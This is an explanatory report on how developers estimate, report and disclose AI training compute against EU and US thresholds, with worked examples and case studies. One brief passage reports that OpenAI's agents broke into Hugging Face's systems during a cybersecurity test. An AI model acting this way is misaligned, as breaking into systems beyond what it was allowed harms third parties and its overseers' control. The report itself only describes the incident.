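The Commission says that a notification may be due once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, but it does not tell developers to add 30% to their estimate before comparing it with the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve and the 30% margin covers nine cases in ten, an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 leaves almost a 40% chance that the run will exceed the threshold. The Commission does not say whether that counts as "reasonably likely", so a developer with such an estimate would be wise to refine it or contact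 the AI Office.

A developer could also abuse a literal reading of the margin. If it privately expected 1.2 × 10^25, it could report 9.5 × 10^24, and the expected figure would still be within 30% of the reported one. That would be hard to defend, since the margin is meant to cover real uncertainty and the developer already has a better estimate.

The Commission wants notifications to give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. That is more precise than the margin of error allows, so the second digit will often be uncertain. Developers should compare the unrounded number with the threshold, because 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 both round to 1.0 × 10^25.

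Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. For the planned run, the notes should explain which tests the 40% came from and whether it allows for restarts, and state that the model is dense and that the formula leaves out attention. Erben and colleagues would add a minimum and maximum duration and the expected rate of hardware failures. With these notes, the developer can replace a single assumption when better information arrives, without redoing the whole estimate.

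### Common mistakes

A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, and typically doubles when the numbers are shortened from 16 to 8 bits. The formula must use the same peak speed that the developer used to calculate utilisation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calculates utilisation against the 16-bit peak for all its runs, even those that use 8-bit numbers. This works as long as anyone who reuses the percentages also multiplies by the 16-bit peak. If the planned run's 40% referred to the 16-bit peak and the developer multiplied it by an 8-bit peak twice as high, the estimate would double to 1.7 × 10^26. The Commission's rule that all operations count equally doesn't solve this problem, because it covers how to count operations, not how fast a chip performs them.

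Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" peak, double the normal, dense one, which applies when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero and the chip can skip them. *Supercharging Olmo-core* explains that a mixture-of-experts model does not qualify just because it leaves most experts unused, since the weights of the chosen experts are not sparse in this way. The dense 16-bit peak of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A developer that took the sparse figure from a data sheet would double its compute estimate, unless it had calculated utilisation against the same figure.

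Leaving out post-training makes the estimate too low. The planned run's 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP covers only pre-training. If the developer expected later training to add a quarter, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The hardware method needs a separate calculation for each stage, because utilisation is usually much lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Twenty days of reinforcement learning on all 30,000 chips would add 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 10% utilisation. Using the 40% from pre-training instead would make the estimate for this stage four times too high.

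The architecture method needs an extra term for text that the model generates. The Commission gives the example of generating 100 samples and keeping the best 10. If all the samples are equally long, training on those 10 takes 60 units of compute (6 operations per parameter for each token), and generating all 100 takes 200 units (2 operations per parameter for each token). A developer that applied 6 × P × D only to the text it kept would leave out more than three quarters of the compute.

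The last mistake is to confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which is easy to do because people often write "FLOPs" for the first and "FLOPS" for the second. The planned cluster has a peak speed of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. To get training compute, the developer must multiply that speed by utilisation and by time in seconds. Entering the 80 days as 1,920 hours would make the result 3,600 times too small. The developer can check the result in petaflop-days, a unit that Kaplan and colleagues used. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Each chip in the planned run has a peak of exactly one petaflop per second, so the run should take 30,000 × 80 × 0.40 = 960,000 petaflop-days, which is again 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

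## How planned and completed figures come apart

Even if a developer estimates a planned run correctly, the completed total can differ because the run changes. Chips may arrive late, a rival may release a better model, or reinforcement learning may work so well that the developer extends it. The planned run from the previous section uses 30,000 chips for 80 days at 40% utilisation, for a total of 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. Adding or losing a day would change that total by about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.25% of the plan.

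### Trouble with the hardware

Hardware trouble usually lowers the total if the developer has fixed the end date, and lengthens the run if it has fixed the amount of data. These invented problems show the scale for the planned run:

| Problem | Total if the end date is fixed | Extra days if the data is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of the 30,000 chips arrive 20 days late | 8% lower | 7 |
| The cluster has only 27,000 chips | 10% lower | 9 |
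| Utilisation is 34% instead of 40% | 15% lower | 14 |
| Failures cost 15 minutes in every three hours | 8% lower | 7 |

A developer that cannot get a large enough cluster may still be able to keep to its plan by joining several smaller ones. OpenAI had to do this for GPT-4.5, with which it was aiming for roughly a tenfold jump. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes a conversation in which OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, recalled that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster". Moving data between clusters is generally slower than within one, so a utilisation figure from a single-cluster test may be too high for a run like this.

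Tootoonchian said that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance, meaning the ability to keep training when parts of the system fail. The computing time lost to a failure depends mostly on how quickly the run recovers. The software regularly saves a copy of the model, and after a failure the developer restarts from the latest copy and repeats the work done since it was saved.

With a failure every three hours, the planned run would stop about 640 times. If the developer lost 15 minutes at each stop, the total would be 160 hours, or almost seven days. Meta lost much less time per failure when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about a 1% loss with failures every three hours, which is less than two minutes per failure.

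Repeated work also makes the two ways of measuring a finished run give different results. Chip records include the steps that the cluster performed twice, while 6 × P × D counts each of them once. Suppose the developer of the planned run finds a fault in its data and goes back to a copy of the model saved ten days earlier. The chips have then done about 10^25 FLOP of work, as much as the whole EU threshold, that doesn't contribute to the final model. By the Commission's reasoning on failed runs, the developer can leave this work out, but it has to know how much there was, because simply multiplying chips by days would include it and make the reported figure too high.

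### Changes of plan

The larger differences come from decisions about when to stop pre-training. A developer may stop early because the loss is no longer falling as fast as expected, or because another project needs the chips. Stopping the planned run after 60 days would cut its total by a quarter. A developer may also extend the run because the model is still improving. This is easy to decide late, since the cluster is already running and the developer only has to find more data and postpone the next project. Twelve more days would add 15% to the planned total. After 97 days, pre-training alone would exceed 10^26.

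Post-training is harder to plan because developers' use of it has changed so fast. When it took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it would raise the total by only 2%. Tripling it raises the total by 40% if it takes a quarter as much compute as pre-training, and doubles the total if the two take equal amounts.

According to one estimate that Epoch AI cited in September 2025, developers could scale up compute for the new kind of post-training that produces "reasoning" models tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than another year, so it is a poor guide for plans made now. But it shows how a sensible allowance for post-training could be far too low by the time pre-training ended.

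A developer can also build several releases on one base model without new pre-training. If it trains each version further from the one before, the total keeps growing. Three later releases that each added 10% of the original pre-training compute would raise the planned run's total from 8.3 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, possibly a year or more after the first release. If each version started from the base model instead, none would total more than 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission treats all these releases as one model, but it gives no worked example of how to add up compute across parallel branches.

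Better algorithms can make a planned run smaller or unnecessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls such an improvement a "compute multiplier". With a twofold multiplier, a developer can get the same result on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. If the developer wants a certain level of performance, the planned run shrinks by half, to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but if it has a fixed budget, it trains a better model with the compute it had planned. A developer that finds a good multiplier in the middle of a run can also abandon the run and start a better one.

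A pause can raise a run's total compute, lower it or leave it unchanged. If a developer postpones a run by six weeks and then carries it out as planned, the total stays the same. The plan may well change, though, because six weeks is enough time to improve the method or get more chips. If a developer pauses in the middle of a run and cannot keep the cluster for longer, the total is lower, just as if it had stopped early. In all of these cases, any date the developer gave for passing a threshold is wrong.

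### How small changes add up

Suppose the planned run changes in three modest ways. Pre-training lasts 15% longer, utilisation is 38% instead of 40%, and the developer adds reinforcement learning that uses a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

| Step | Factor | Total (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for pre-training | – | 8.3 |
| 92 days instead of 80 | × 1.15 | 9.5 |
| 38% utilisation instead of 40% | × 0.95 | 9.1 |
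| Reinforcement learning | × 1.25 | 11.3 |

The final total is 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 37% above the plan and over the American threshold. No single change exceeds 30%, the Commission's margin for an acceptable estimate, but together they do. The changes compound because each one applies to the result of the earlier ones. For example, reinforcement learning adds 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but would have added only 2.1 × 10^25 if pre-training had gone as planned.

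The model's training compute is still below 10^26 operations when pre-training ends, and it passes that threshold about two fifths of the way through reinforcement learning. By then the developer has probably stopped thinking about the estimate it made before the run.

Most of the 37% gap arose because the developer left reinforcement learning out of its plan, and only a little came from bad luck or poor forecasting. If the plan had included reinforcement learning from the start, the developer would have planned for 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, finished 9% above that, and known from the first day that it was likely to cross the threshold. A developer that wants to narrow the gap should therefore start with the scope of its plan, because a more exact utilisation figure would have helped much less here.

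The same planned figure can also turn out to be too high. If the run had been 15% shorter, with the same loss of utilisation and no reinforcement learning, the total would have been 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 19% below plan.

### Two companies that changed their plans

Anthropic has publicly postponed a large pre-training run. In its stock market listing papers, filed on 26 October 2026, it said that it had delayed pre-training of a new base model to protect its weights against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* put the delay at more than a month. A month after the filing, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends).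 He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

Amodei described a postponement, but the headlines varied. NDTV wrote that Anthropic "halts" training, StanislavKrym wrote that pre-training "is paused", and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a delay. The difference matters for a compute figure because a developer that halts a run has already used part of the total, whereas one that postpones the start has used no compute on pre-training and still has only a plan.

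Anthropic gave dates but no FLOP figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this changed the planned compute. The total could be the same as before or larger. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for frontier language models, a run that starts six weeks later would be about 20% larger. This estimate is very rough, because an industry-wide trend is weak evidence about one company's next run.

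The postponed run may also restart on a different cluster. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training its most sensitive models. If the run moves to one of them, the developer needs a new chip count and a new utilisation test, and its old hardware estimate is of little use. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

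UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research on the next model continues, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Even the new date is provisional, because he also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a listing document carries legal risk. That seems fair. The filing is decent evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show how firm the November plan was.

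A commenter under StanislavKrym's post also suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training a generation of models and be about to use its chips to post-train them, as it would have done anyway. There is no evidence for this suspicion. But if a developer did postpone its next run and use the chips this way, the completed totals of its existing models would rise while the next model's total stayed at zero.

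In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have dangerous hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations.

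OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the hold ended on 28 August, although OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In August, the company referred to a planned run, and in September to one it had "restarted", so it is unclear whether the run had used any compute before the hold. OpenAI gave no planned or completed FLOP figure for it.

OpenAI intended to release Astra soon, and the larger runs it held back were for future versions. In a case like this, total training compute can keep growing after a release. If the later versions build on the same weights, their reinforcement learning adds to the compute OpenAI has already spent, and a figure from the first release would soon be too low.

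OpenAI's new safeguards also use compute. The company now monitors its most capable models during reinforcement learning with tools, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. On a cluster of fixed size, monitoring would take about a sixth of the compute shared between it and that inference, leaving less for the model's attempts at its tasks. Monitoring that only watches for dangerous behaviour does not make the model more capable, so it probably falls outside the EU count. A developer that estimates reinforcement learning compute from the number of chips and days used would have to subtract it.

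### When the forecast came from outside

GPT-5 is the best-known model that used less training compute than expected, but the expected figure was an extrapolation from earlier models, and OpenAI never published such a plan. Each new number in the GPT series had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer points out that, on that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

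Epoch AI's explanation combines two of the causes above, better algorithms and larger post-training. It estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training spends $20 million instead, while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies with the test. The dollar amounts are also only illustrative, since Epoch AI suggests elsewhere in the article that GPT-4.5 may have cost not much less than $500 million.

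According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more compute for every attempt, and it needs many experiments and carefully made training tasks. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI's analyst Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster. On this account, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had.

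The account is plausible, but it is an outsider's reconstruction of decisions inside a company. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build "GPT-5". If so, OpenAI may have built the very large model it planned, more or less as intended, and then named it differently. Comparing the two models by name would then show very little about how far OpenAI departed from its plans.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast is easier to check because he put a number on it. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected the training compute of frontier models to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, his trend gives these figures for two models from 2025:

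| Model | Aschenbrenner's trend (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3, February 2025 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0.6 |

With one model well above the line and the other well below it, the trend described the industry reasonably well but would have predicted both models badly. The second row is also much less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI's probable range for Claude Opus 4 runs from a fifth to about three quarters of the trend. Both figures in the comparison come from outsiders, and an error in either would look like a gap between plan and result.

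### Plans that can be set beside results

A proper comparison requires planned and completed figures from the same developer, for the same model and under the same counting rules. No developer seems to have published such a pair for a frontier model, and the closest cases each miss at least one of these requirements.

Anthropic's 2023 fundraising documents described a future model that would take about 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers' plans rarely include such a figure. But Anthropic has not said which released model, if any, came out of that plan, and Epoch AI's figures for Claude models are estimates. For Inflection-2, the developer announced the completed figure in 2023, but no planned figure seems to be public.

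Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Llama 4 was training on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100 chips, whereas the training run reportedly used about 32,000. The two numbers can both be right, because a company can use part of a cluster for one model and the rest for other work. But an outsider who put the full cluster into the hardware formula would have got a total about three times too high, even with the right duration and utilisation.

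Some plans include a release date but no compute figure. Anthropic intended to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Amodei would later say only that it would arrive at some point. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Anthropic trained the model as planned, changed it or stopped training early.

These cases are too few and too incomplete to give a typical size for the gap. They are also not a random sample, because companies choose which plans to reveal and the press pays more attention to delays than to runs that go as planned. The 37% in the worked example follows from its assumptions and is only an illustration. Anyone who needs a real margin would have to use a developer's own records to compare its estimates before several runs with the totals afterwards.

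## What developers have published and what outsiders estimate

Developers have no common way of telling the public how much compute a model took. Some publish a total in FLOP, some publish a number from which outsiders can calculate one, and some publish nothing. Each of these examples shows a different form of disclosure:

| What the developer gave | Example | When | Delay after the model's announcement |
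|---|---|---|---|
| A total in FLOP | Inflection-2: about 10^25 | November 2023 | None |
| Chip-hours | DeepSeek-V3: 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips | December 2024 | None |
| A ratio | Grok-3: ten times the compute of earlier leading models | February 2025 | None |
| A position relative to a threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: not a 10^26 FLOP model | By 2 March 2025 | About a week |
| Nothing | GPT-4 | March 2023 | No figure |

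Even a total in FLOP can be too vague to show whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Inflection AI gave only a rounded figure for Inflection-2, about 10^25 FLOP, which is also the EU threshold. The true total could be 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, or 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it.

DeepSeek's disclosure was more useful, although the company never stated a total. Besides the chip-hours, its technical report gave the number of active parameters (37 billion) and training tokens (14.8 trillion), so 6 × P × D comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the H800's peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the chip-hours would give 10^25 FLOP. The two figures agree if utilisation was about a third, which is well within the usual range. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that the training run itself was below the EU threshold.

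Readers can't reliably convert a compute ratio into FLOP without knowing the baseline. When xAI introduced Grok-3, it gave the model's training compute as a multiple of that used for "previous state-of-the-art models" but didn't name them. If it meant GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute would put Grok-3 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is more than twice as high.

After Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note reposted by Willison (2025). Anthropic didn't mention the EU threshold, but the cost suggests that the model exceeded it. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation,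 that is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold.

OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report that it would give no details of the model's training compute, because of competition and the safety implications of such large models. It does not seem to have published the figure since, so nearly all claims about GPT-4's compute come from leaks and outside estimates.

### Transparency scores and successive releases

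Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, a company gets credit for disclosing the compute of its final training run only if it reports a total for all stages of training, to at least one significant figure, and explains how it measured that total. There is no partial credit for this item.

One significant figure is enough to compare models but not always enough to apply a threshold. A developer could write 1 × 10^26 for any total from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. The European Commission asks for two significant figures, so 1.0 × 10^26 would mean a total between 9.95 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26.

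According to the index, disclosure improved in 2024 and declined again in 2025, with persistent gaps in what companies revealed about data and compute. Because the index scores companies, it is less suited to showing whether a developer keeps up its disclosure from one model to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined this for 41 releases from 17 model families, using 24 of the index's pre-training indicators, four of which were about compute.

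Islam and Zaman gave one point for each requirement that a release's official documentation met. They counted information from an older report only if the developer had stated that it still applied. A chatbot, GPT-5.6, proposed the scores, and both authors checked them all. The second author reviewed these scores instead of scoring independently, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

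Only two of the 41 releases met the requirement on final training compute, and only two met the one on the length of development. Some developers had published chip-hours or a compute budget but got no credit because they hadn't explained the method or said which stage of training the number covered.

Despite this result, outsiders should be able to estimate pre-training compute for most of the models in the study with 6 × P × D. The study covered models whose weights are available, so outsiders can usually find the number of parameters (P), and 37 of the 41 releases met the requirement on the size of the training data (D). Outsiders usually have neither number for closed models such as GPT-4, which the study left out.

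Later releases were often less well documented than earlier ones. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek scored 6 on its first three entries, then 5, 4 and 3. Across all families, releases gained credit on an indicator 28 times and lost it 38 times. Ten of those losses were on compute indicators, a larger share than expected given that only four of the 24 indicators concern compute, although a few families with many releases could have produced that result.

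An unchanged score can also include a lost point. The OLMo models are among the most open, since their developer publishes the training code and data. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 lost the point for final training compute and gained one for the hardware used. The older report is still available, but readers can't assume that it describes the newer model.

### How outsiders estimate a closed model

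Epoch AI uses the same two formulas as developers when it can, but relies on rumours, leaks and press reports instead of records. It based its GPT-4 estimate on the hardware. Transformer reports that, according to leaked data, the run used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, these chips would have performed 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 corresponds to a utilisation of 31 to 35%. A utilisation of 25 to 45% would give 1.5 to 3.0 × 10^25. That whole range is above the EU threshold and far below the American one, so the uncertainty makes no legal difference unless the leaked data were wrong.

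Reports about newer models leave more room for error. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, so it is not independent evidence. Infobae gives no FLOP total and doesn't say what type of chip OpenAI used. Assuming a peak speed of 1 to 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation of 20 to 40%, the total could be from 1.6 × 10^26 to 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a sixfold range that is entirely above 10^26. The calculation also assumes that the whole cluster worked only on this model throughout, and Llama 4 shows that this is not a safe assumption.

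Outsiders can also use a company's stock of chips to rule out very large runs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 and probably more. Such a run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he told Transformer would be "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them for users and experiments. This is decent evidence against a run of that size in early 2025, but it doesn't help much in determining whether OpenAI used 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

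When Epoch AI has no usable information about the hardware or the model, it uses test scores to infer how much compute the model probably took, based on models with similar scores and known compute. The average error in Epoch AI's own test was a factor of 2.2. With an error of that size, an estimate of 10^26 FLOP could mean a true total of 4.5 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^26. For Claude Opus 4, the top of Epoch AI's probable range is four times the bottom.

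I expect this method to work less well for recent models than it did in the test, because it depends on a stable link between compute and scores.

If a developer finds better training methods, its models score higher for the same compute, so anyone who estimates compute from those scores will overestimate it. The error is likely to be largest for the most efficient developers.

Some models have no training compute estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, but only 44 had a known training compute value. The dataset also leaves out any model whose developer never revealed that it exists. Epoch AI thinks the public probably knows about the largest models, though it sometimes learns of them well after training.

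Epoch AI's figures are also not final. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the highest estimate to date from Epoch AI's database and warns that recent values and those for undisclosed models can still change. Plotting the highest estimate can bias the chart upward, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. That estimate sets the line until Epoch AI revises it or a larger model comes out. Citations of these estimates should include the date and confidence label.

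### McCandlish's statement about the 2026 Claude models

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to the Chinese news agency 财联社, these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic had previously made a similar claim about a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

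McCandlish did not name the models, give their totals or explain how Anthropic counted. "Most" could mean just over half or all but one. The models below the threshold could be mainly smaller, cheaper ones, although at least some must have been among the best available when they came out.

The counting method could determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose Anthropic pre-trained a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then made three releases, each of which continued from the previous one and added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If it counted all the training behind each release, the totals would be 9, 11 and 13 × 10^25 FLOP, and the last two would be above the threshold. If it counted only pre-training, or only what each release added, all three would be below.

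The statement also covers only released models. A developer could train a very large model, keep it for internal use and release only smaller models distilled from it. Every released model might then be below 10^26 FLOP even if the original was far above it. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this in 2026, but McCandlish's claim would still be true if it had.

No outsider has publicly verified the claim. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for a report in November 2026 on how fast the company was progressing. McCandlish described that access in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), mentioning test scores for unreleased models, estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, but not training compute.

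Outside estimates neither confirm nor refute the claim. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, is 1.5 × 10^26. Together, the claim and this estimate imply that most of the 2026 models took less compute than a model Anthropic had released the year before. Better training methods could explain this, or the estimate could be too high, as the lower end of Epoch AI's range is only half the American threshold. The LessWrong estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for what is probably Mythos 5 is also compatible with the claim, since that model could be one of the exceptions.

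The statement is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast of around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. But Epoch AI counts training runs rather than releases, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model, as one model. One company's releases are also not enough to determine which scenario was closest.

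Anthropic's spending shows that it could have afforded training runs much larger than 10^26 FLOP. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or just over 2% of that spending. Even at 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, it would cost less than a tenth of that spending.

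A budget that large does not contradict McCandlish, because final runs can be a small part of a company's research spending. For the same reason, nobody can infer the size of a run from the budget. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

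On balance, the claim is plausible. Anthropic said in March 2025 that its future models would be "much bigger" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but if that model took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with four times as much compute would still be below 10^26. However, the statement is almost useless as evidence about any particular Claude model.

### Secrecy and its costs

Developers that withhold the figure usually do so for competitive reasons. A rival can learn fairly little from the total alone, because it doesn't reveal the model's size, the data or the training methods. Together with test scores, however, it shows how efficient the developer is. If a developer published a figure of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that had needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a model of similar quality would learn that a method using much less compute exists, and would have a good reason to look for it.

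Anthropic also makes a safety argument. It redacted much of METR's November report, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good argument for keeping training methods secret but a much weaker one for withholding a compute total, because others could learn from the total that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it.

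Developers sometimes publish sensitive data about their training runs when they see a benefit. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and noted that companies rarely share such data.

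These curves can't replace compute figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A larger run, better data or a better algorithm could produce such a drop, and outsiders can't separate these causes without knowing the compute. The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Because companies measure loss on different data and split text into tokens differently, outsiders can't directly compare the two companies' curves.

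The main argument for publishing compute is that the alternatives are poor. Researchers use outside estimates to study how fast AI is progressing and to forecast how many models a threshold will cover, but an error of a factor of two can move a model across that threshold. Voluntary statements don't solve this, because developers choose when to make them. xAI advertised how much compute Grok-3 had used, while Anthropic said that its models had used less than people might think. Outsiders who collect only such statements will get a skewed picture.

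Publishing training compute would take developers little extra work, since many of them must estimate the figure for the authorities anyway. The commercial harm also shrinks with time. If a developer published a total a year after release, rivals would learn about a model it had probably replaced, and researchers could still correct their estimates. In Anthropic's case, McCandlish has already revealed that a model can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is what a competitor would most like to know. Naming the models and giving each total to one significant figure would help rivals much less than it would help anyone trying to check that claim.

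## When each law requires a report

The EU's AI Act is the only law with a compute threshold that clearly requires developers to report a figure in FLOP to an authority, and they may have to do so before training begins. California uses compute to decide which developers its law covers but does not require them to report the amount. A developer may therefore have to notify the EU about a model more than six months before it has to publish anything under California's law. The US federal government proposed quarterly reports on planned training runs in 2024 but dropped the idea when a new president took office.

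### The European Union

The EU's reporting duty, in Article 52(1) of the AI Act, applies to "providers", the companies that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market under their own name. A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model passes 10^25 FLOP or after "it becomes known" that it will. The EU revised parts of the Act in 2026, but the Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July, still has this deadline.

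The two weeks can therefore start when either completed or planned compute passes the threshold, and the difference matters most for runs that end just above it. For example, a developer that plans to spread 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP evenly over 80 days would pass the threshold on about day 73. If only completed compute counted, the notification would be due on day 87, a week after the run ended. Because planned compute counts too, it is due around the start of the run.

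The two weeks start when a developer makes the estimate that the European Commission expects before pre-training. A developer that makes its estimate three months ahead has to notify about eleven weeks before training begins. One that makes it the day before has until 13 days after training begins. Developers could gain a little time by estimating late, but the Act refers to what they know, not when they do a formal calculation. A company that has reserved 30,000 chips for 80 days would struggle to claim that it doesn't know the run will pass 10^25 FLOP.

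Providers must notify the European Commission, in practice its AI Office. Recital 112, an explanatory passage reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, names the AI Office directly. Providers must send the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform the Commission uses for such documents.

Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines contain a general duty to correct a compute figure after notification. The Commission tells providers to keep tracking their compute if the first estimate is below the threshold, but once a provider has notified, the model's status no longer depends on the exact number. The Commission can still get the completed figure by asking for it. Providers must draw up technical documentation for each model they place on the market, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, and the Act's Annex XI includes training compute in that documentation.

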